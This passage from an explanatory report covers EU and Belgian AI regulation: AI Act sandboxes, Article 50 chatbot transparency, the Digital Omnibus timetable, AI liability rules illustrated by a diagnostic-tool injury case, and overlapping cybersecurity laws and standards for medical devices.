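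She was right about the timetable. The Act originally gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to have a sandbox running, and she warned that some might have less than a year to prepare because the Commission still had to set the detailed rules. In April 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) noted that the Commission had not yet adopted them. It also warned that differences in national authorities' resources would make the sandboxes unequal, and that companies might choose the least strict.

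### A customer-service chatbot under Article 50

Many companies that will never enter a sandbox use chatbots. For them, the Knowledge Centre Data & Society published *AI Act transparantievereisten* in 2026, a guide to Article 50 with three checkpoints. Suppose a software firm sells a chatbot under its own name to a Flemish web shop, which uses it to answer questions about deliveries and returns.

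At the first checkpoint, the shop finds out whether the AI Act covers the chatbot. A chatbot built on a language model is an AI system, but a menu that only leads customers through fixed questions and answers probably isn't, because it infers nothing from what they type.

The second checkpoint covers which duties apply and to whom. For each duty, the shop asks whether it applies, whether there is an exception and what compliance would involve in practice. The guide recommends assessing every duty separately, because one system can trigger several duties and one company can be both provider and deployer.

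The most obvious duty falls on the provider, who must design the chatbot so that customers know they are talking to a machine. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, the duty applies to systems designed for a genuine two-way exchange with people, as this one is. An exception applies if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that the system is artificial. A robot icon might be enough for some customers, but a chatbot called "Sophie" with a photograph of a woman would hardly qualify. A short notice costs almost nothing, so relying on the exception makes little sense.

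Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must also mark the output so that software can detect its origin. This duty too falls on the software firm, unless an exception applies. The shop would have its own duties as a deployer if, for example, the chatbot analysed callers' voices to detect anger, or if the shop published deepfakes. With an ordinary text chatbot, the shop may have no duty under Article 50. But if the shop has the chatbot built and runs it under its own name, the shop is the provider and has the provider's duties.

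The third checkpoint concerns how the customer gets the information. It must be clear, easy to distinguish from everything else on the screen, accessible to people with disabilities and given no later than the first interaction, so a sentence in the general terms and conditions would not be enough.

The guide is most useful for identifying roles, which companies easily get wrong. It can't settle borderline cases. Even the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 are not binding, and the EU Court of Justice will ultimately decide whether they are right, as a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons (2026) pointed out.

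### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

Companies also need to know when each duty begins, and the Digital Omnibus on AI changed several dates in 2026. Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *brAInfood* (2026), published on 26 August, provides a new timeline. The current timetable, including the dates that had already passed, is as follows.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans and the duty on AI literacy |
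| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of output from older generative systems; new ban on certain sexual content |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |

The high-risk rules for Annex III were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, so the firm with the CV-screening model gained sixteen months. Makers of products under Annex I gained a year. The change was small for the web shop's supplier. Only the marking duty was deferred, and only for generative systems that were on the market or in service before 2 August 2026 (Gleiss Lutz, 2026).

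The new ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate sexual images of children, or intimate content without the consent of the person shown. It applies even to providers who never intended such use if the result is foreseeable and reproducible and they have not taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

Other changes relax the Act's requirements. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must take measures to help them learn. AI in machinery now only has to meet its own sector's safety rules. Some of the relief for small and medium-sized firms now extends to slightly larger ones. Providers and deployers of any AI system, not just high-risk ones, may now process sensitive personal data to find and reduce bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, would not suffice. This could make discrimination easier to detect.

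### Direct routes into policy

The Knowledge Centre also sent the Commission feedback on its 2020 White Paper on AI, the policy document that preceded the draft Act, as AIhub's *European Commission AI white paper* (2020) reported. But more than 1,200 people and organisations responded to the consultation, and no particular sentence of the Act can be traced to the Knowledge Centre.

Some CiTiP scholars have had closer access to policymaking through expert bodies. Valcke was vice-chair of CAHAI, a Council of Europe committee that examined from 2019 to 2021 what a treaty on AI might contain. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members. A successor committee negotiated the treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024, and governments decided on the final text. Smuha worked for the Commission in Brussels and coordinated its High-Level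 Expert Group on AI. Yordanova considers the creation of that group in 2018 the first significant step towards the Act. Smuha's later criticism suggests that scholars who take part in such work don't necessarily support the result.

Valcke has more direct power through her seat on the executive board of BIPT, the Belgian telecoms regulator. BIPT already coordinates the supervision of online platforms in Belgium under the EU's Digital Services Act, and the federal government has also planned a coordinating role for it under the AI Act. In that role, BIPT would have to judge, for example, whether a company has classified its system correctly. Valcke edited a commentary on the Act, and few people in Belgium know the law as well as she does. A regulator without such knowledge would depend more on what companies tell it.

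The same combination can create a conflict of interest. If the web shop's supplier followed the Knowledge Centre's guide and BIPT later ruled against its chatbot, the decision would imply that a centre in which Valcke's research group is a partner had given bad advice. A company under investigation could also be a partner in one of CiTiP's European projects. Readers may also take an opinion in the commentary as a hint of what the regulator will do, even though Valcke is only one member of the board.

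There is no sign that any of this has affected a decision. De Bruyne took over responsibility for CiTiP the same month Valcke joined BIPT's board, which partly separated Valcke's two roles, though she may still help run the centre. The simplest safeguard would be for Valcke to stay out of cases that involve the centre's partners or its advice, and for BIPT to announce publicly when she does.

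## Who pays when AI causes harm, and who must keep it secure

The AI Act does not entitle anyone to compensation, so people harmed by an AI system have to rely on liability law, which is mostly national. It offers two main kinds of claim. Under fault-based liability, the victim must prove that someone caused the damage by acting carelessly or breaking a rule. Under product liability, which the EU harmonised in 1985, the victim need only prove that a product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. The manufacturer then has to pay even if it was careful, unless it has one of a few defences.

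AI makes all of this harder to prove. An engineer can open a faulty infusion pump and find the broken part, but a trained model consists of millions of numbers, none of which looks wrong. Even a good model makes some mistakes, so a single wrong answer doesn't prove a defect. If the software has changed since the accident, the version that caused the harm may no longer exist. Many parties may also be at fault, such as the firm that collected the data, the firm that trained the model and the customer that set it up.

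Fault is also difficult to establish because Belgian law generally treats conduct as careless only if the person could have foreseen some damage. A developer can argue that nobody could have predicted what the system did. The victim can answer that anyone who sells a system known to be unpredictable should expect it to go wrong at some point. Belgian courts have not yet settled the question.

### The two proposals of 2022

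In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives to deal with these problems. De Bruyne, Dheu and Ducuing evaluated both in *The European Commission's approach to extra-contractual liability and AI* (2023). De Bruyne now heads CiTiP.

The AI Liability Directive dealt with fault-based claims. It left the meaning of fault largely to national law and changed how victims could prove their case. A court could order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence if the victim had shown the claim was plausible and had tried to get the evidence directly. If the company refused, the court would presume it had breached its duty of care. The court could also presume that the defendant's fault had influenced the system's output. A rejected job applicant who could show that a provider had broken the AI Act's rules on training data would not have had to prove that the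 bad data led to the rejection. The applicant would still have had to prove that the rejection caused a loss, and the provider could have rebutted the presumption.

The revised Product Liability Directive extended the definition of a product to software. It required courts to consider a system's ability to keep learning when deciding whether the system was defective. The directive too contained rules on disclosure and presumptions.

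De Bruyne and colleagues welcomed both proposals but wanted lawmakers to refine them. They criticised unclear terms, the position of claimants and the uncertain fit with other EU laws, and found many problems of interpretation in the fault-based rules. For example, when deciding whether there was "fault", Belgian courts traditionally asked whether a person had acted knowingly and willingly, as well as whether the act was wrongful. The proposal didn't make clear whether they could continue to do so.

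A more fundamental objection was that the revised Product Liability Directive tried to capture all liability issues with AI systems and so lost its connection to the idea of a product. Traditional product liability assumes that a manufacturer finishes a thing, sells it and loses control over it. Much AI software is closer to a service, because the developer keeps running and changing it. The objection is conceptually right, but a separate regime for services would have forced victims to work out which regime applied. An injured patient, for example, might have had to find out whether the software ran on the hospital's scanner or on a distant server, even though the difference doesn't matter to the patient.

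### One law adopted, one withdrawn

The product liability proposal became Directive (EU) 2024/2853 in October 2024. The adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), addresses some of the criticisms. Its definition of the manufacturer's control is fuller than the proposal's and includes the ability to supply software updates. Courts can require a company to present its evidence in a form that the victim can understand, though they can also order victims to disclose evidence to the company. Other terms remain vague. For example, a court may have to decide whether a victim faces "excessive difficulties" in proving a defect, a phrase the directive doesn't define. Lawmakers did not accept the objection about the concept of a product. There is no sign that the article led to any of these changes.

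According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the Commission formally withdrew the AI Liability Directive on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and the member states' governments. There were also substantive reasons to withdraw it. Li and Schütte argued in *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* that differences between national liability laws might keep the directive from reaching its potential. It would have added a common set of presumptions to 27 different national concepts of fault. The new product liability rules also let many victims claim compensation without proving fault.

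The case against withdrawal is that those rules cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. An applicant unfairly rejected by a CV-screening model therefore has to use national law, which differs between countries.

Some critics wanted a much stronger law. Fernandez (2023), in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, called for strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for general-purpose AI. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study by an outside expert, favoured strict liability for high-risk systems. These arguments support a different law and do little to defend the one the Commission withdrew. The withdrawal probably made little difference to injured people.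 Victims of discrimination lost more, since the proposal would have given them access to evidence they otherwise struggle to get.

Belgium has until 9 December 2026 to transpose the new directive. The rules it must change are in Articles 6.41 to 6.55 of the Civil Code, according to the law firm ALTIUS's *The new Product Liability Directive*. On 18 July 2026 the federal government approved a preliminary draft law that would partially transpose the directive, according to news.belgium.be's *Transposition de la directive européenne relative à la responsabilité* (2026). That left less than five months for advice from the Council of State and a vote in parliament, and it is unclear whether parliament has adopted the law. If Belgium misses the deadline, victims won't be able to rely directly on the directive against a private company. Belgian courts would have to interpret the old rules in line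 with the new ones as far as the wording allows.

### A diagnostic tool that misses a brain bleed

Suppose a Belgian hospital uses an AI tool that checks brain scans for bleeding. After the manufacturer updates it over the internet, the tool misses a bleed. The radiologist trusts the result, and the patient goes home and suffers lasting brain damage.

Under the old rules, the patient's claim might fail because Belgium defines products as tangible goods only. According to the law firm CMS, software generally counts if it comes on a physical carrier, but not if the customer downloads it or uses it online. The Association Henri Capitant (2025), a lawyers' association, instead writes in its Belgian report that the rules are accepted as applying to software and that current scholars don't dispute that they apply to AI. The patient would have a stronger claim if the tool came built into the scanner.

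The patient would then have to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link. A Belgian court can order a company to hand over a document and, in exceptional cases, can shift the burden of proof. But the patient first has to know which document to ask for. The manufacturer also has a good defence, because it can argue that the defect didn't exist when it put the tool on the market and that the update introduced it.

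The patient could instead sue the hospital for carelessness. The patient would have to show that a reasonable radiologist would have checked the scan more closely, or that the hospital should have tested the update. Since January 2025 the Civil Code has allowed partial compensation when it is uncertain whether the fault caused the damage. If a court thinks it 60% likely that a proper check would have prevented the injury, the patient gets 60% of the damages. The hospital might also be liable without fault as the custodian of a defective thing, though a court might not apply this rule to software alone.

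The new rules cover products first supplied or first used after 9 December 2026. They can also cover an older tool if an update after that date substantially changes it, because the preamble treats such a tool as newly marketed. If Belgium has transposed the directive, the patient's position improves in several ways.

The software is a product regardless of how the hospital received it. The patient still has to prove the injury, the defect and the causal link, but can ask the court to order disclosure of evidence after presenting enough facts to make the claim plausible. The most useful evidence would be the tool's test results from before and after the update, its logs for the scan and reports of similar errors from other hospitals. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

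The court presumes that the tool was defective if the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, if the tool broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once the defect is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of such a defect. If the case is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. It could show, for example, that the bleed was too small for any tool to find, or that earlier treatment would not have helped.

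The manufacturer can no longer avoid liability by showing that its own update introduced the defect. It can still argue that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has removed this defence for the product. *Development risks defence in the digital age* warns that this defence could leave victims of AI without a claim and argues for eliminating it or interpreting it to prevent that result. The defence would probably fail in this example, because the defect was discoverable if running the updated tool on a few thousand old scans would have revealed it.

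So the manufacturer pays. If a supplier's defective component contributed, the patient can claim the full amount from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can sue its importer or its authorised representative. The hospital is liable as a manufacturer only if it substantially modified the tool, but it may still be liable under national law.

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added little here. Its preamble excluded damage caused by human decisions on which the AI system had only given advice, and the radiologist's decision was one of these.

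### The same tool under four security laws

The outcome would be similar if a hacker had tampered with the tool. Poor security can make a product defective, and the manufacturer can't reduce its liability to the patient by arguing that a third party exploited the weakness. Separate laws are meant to prevent such attacks.

*Cybersecurity of medical devices* (Biasin and Kamenjašević, 2022) begins with the attacks on hospitals and devices during the COVID-19 pandemic. It examines the challenges that the AI Act and the NIS2 Directive, both then proposals, would bring to a field that already had its own product rules. *New Cybersecurity Requirements for Medical Devices in the EU* (Biasin, Yaşar and Kamenjašević, 2023) extends the analysis to EU laws on health records and data sharing. The Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act regulate products, while NIS2 regulates organisations in important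 sectors. The Cyber Resilience Act, which came later, sets security rules for digital products in general.

| Law | Who has duties for the diagnostic tool | Main security duty | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | Develop the software to the state of the art, including information security | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days |
| AI Act (high-risk rules from August 2028) | Mainly the manufacturer, as provider | Protect the system against attacks such as manipulated training data | Breaches of fundamental rights |
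| NIS2 Directive | Hospital and manufacturer, if large enough | Manage risks to their own networks and from their suppliers | Warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Nobody, since it excludes medical devices | None | None |

The overlap is greatest after an attack. If someone breaks into the hospital's network and alters the tool's results, the hospital has to warn the national cybersecurity authority. It may also have to notify the data protection regulator within 72 hours if the attack affected patients' data. The manufacturer reports to the medical device regulator. If the attacker got in through the manufacturer's own network, the manufacturer may also have to file a NIS2 report. These reports may all describe the same event, but their deadlines and forms differ.

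Lawmakers removed some of the duplication. For medical devices, the AI Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, because the device rules already cover injuries. The final version of NIS2 also clarified when a sector's own law takes priority. Biasin explained in Citeline's *Cybersecurity Update* that the sector's requirements must be at least equivalent to those of NIS2. The device rules would be unlikely to meet that test for a manufacturer's whole organisation, because they cover the safety of the device and not other systems an attacker might enter through, such as a payroll server.

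NIS2 covers healthcare and the makers of certain medical devices (Su and Yesiltuna, 2024), but it leaves a gap by generally exempting small companies. A start-up with 20 employees can therefore sell a diagnostic tool to large hospitals without having to secure its own network under NIS2. Hospitals have to manage the risk from their suppliers, so they may demand similar measures by contract, but a small hospital has little power to check that they are in place.

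The Cyber Resilience Act leaves another gap. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) mentions baby monitors and smartwatches among the products covered. The maker of the diagnostic tool, which looks for brain bleeds, has no such duty. Under the device rules, the maker must report a vulnerability only if it amounts to a serious incident, and then usually has 15 days.

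### How standards turn legal duties into technical ones

The AI Act requires a high-risk system to withstand attempts to alter its performance, but this requirement is too general for an engineer to test a product against. A harmonised standard can specify which attacks to simulate, how much accuracy the system may lose and which results to record. Koen Vranckaert works on this subject at CiTiP.

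The Commission first asks the European standards organisations for a standard that covers certain legal requirements. Committees of experts, many of them from industry, then write it. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a manufacturer that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that chooses another method has to show that it works as well. This is expensive for a small firm, so the standard can become the normal way to comply.

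This gives the committees considerable power. When they decide how many missed bleeds are acceptable, they make a choice about patients' safety that looks like a technical detail. The Court of Justice has partly recognised the legal importance of their work. It held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public must have free access to the toy safety standards at issue in the case.

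Following a standard protects the manufacturer less against a patient's claim than against a regulator. In Belgium, following the rules doesn't by itself prove that someone took enough care. The country's highest court has held, for example, that railway companies had to take due care at unguarded level crossings as well as meet their regulatory obligations. But ignoring a standard can count as evidence of fault, because the Civil Code requires judges to consider good professional practice.

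### What the European Parliament's study adds

The Parliament's study of these overlaps, *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* by Graux, Garstka and colleagues, concluded that each law is well targeted on its own but that together they create significant complexity. Agence Europe's report *AI Act, GDPR, DMA* dates the study to 30 October. The study's conclusion supports Biasin and Kamenjašević's concern that adding general laws to sector rules creates new difficulties. The two sources are not entirely independent, since Graux and Garstka work at Timelex, a law firm co-founded by the founder of CiTiP's predecessor.

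The study deals mainly with general digital laws, so not all of its findings apply to medical devices. One of its examples is redundant impact assessments. A public hospital that uses AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first may have to assess the effects on fundamental rights under the AI Act and on data protection under the GDPR. The AI Act lets the hospital build the fundamental rights assessment on the GDPR one, which saves some work. The brain-scan tool would normally need only the GDPR assessment, because the AI Act doesn't require a fundamental rights assessment for systems that are high-risk only as medical devices.

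The study also covers the overlap between the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, according to CADE's *EU AI Act faces complexity test*. Lawmakers have already reduced this overlap for most products by treating a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements as also meeting those of the AI Act. The maker of the brain-scan tool can't use this rule because the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover its product. The maker has to show separately that the tool meets the device rules and the AI Act, although it may combine the tests and paperwork.
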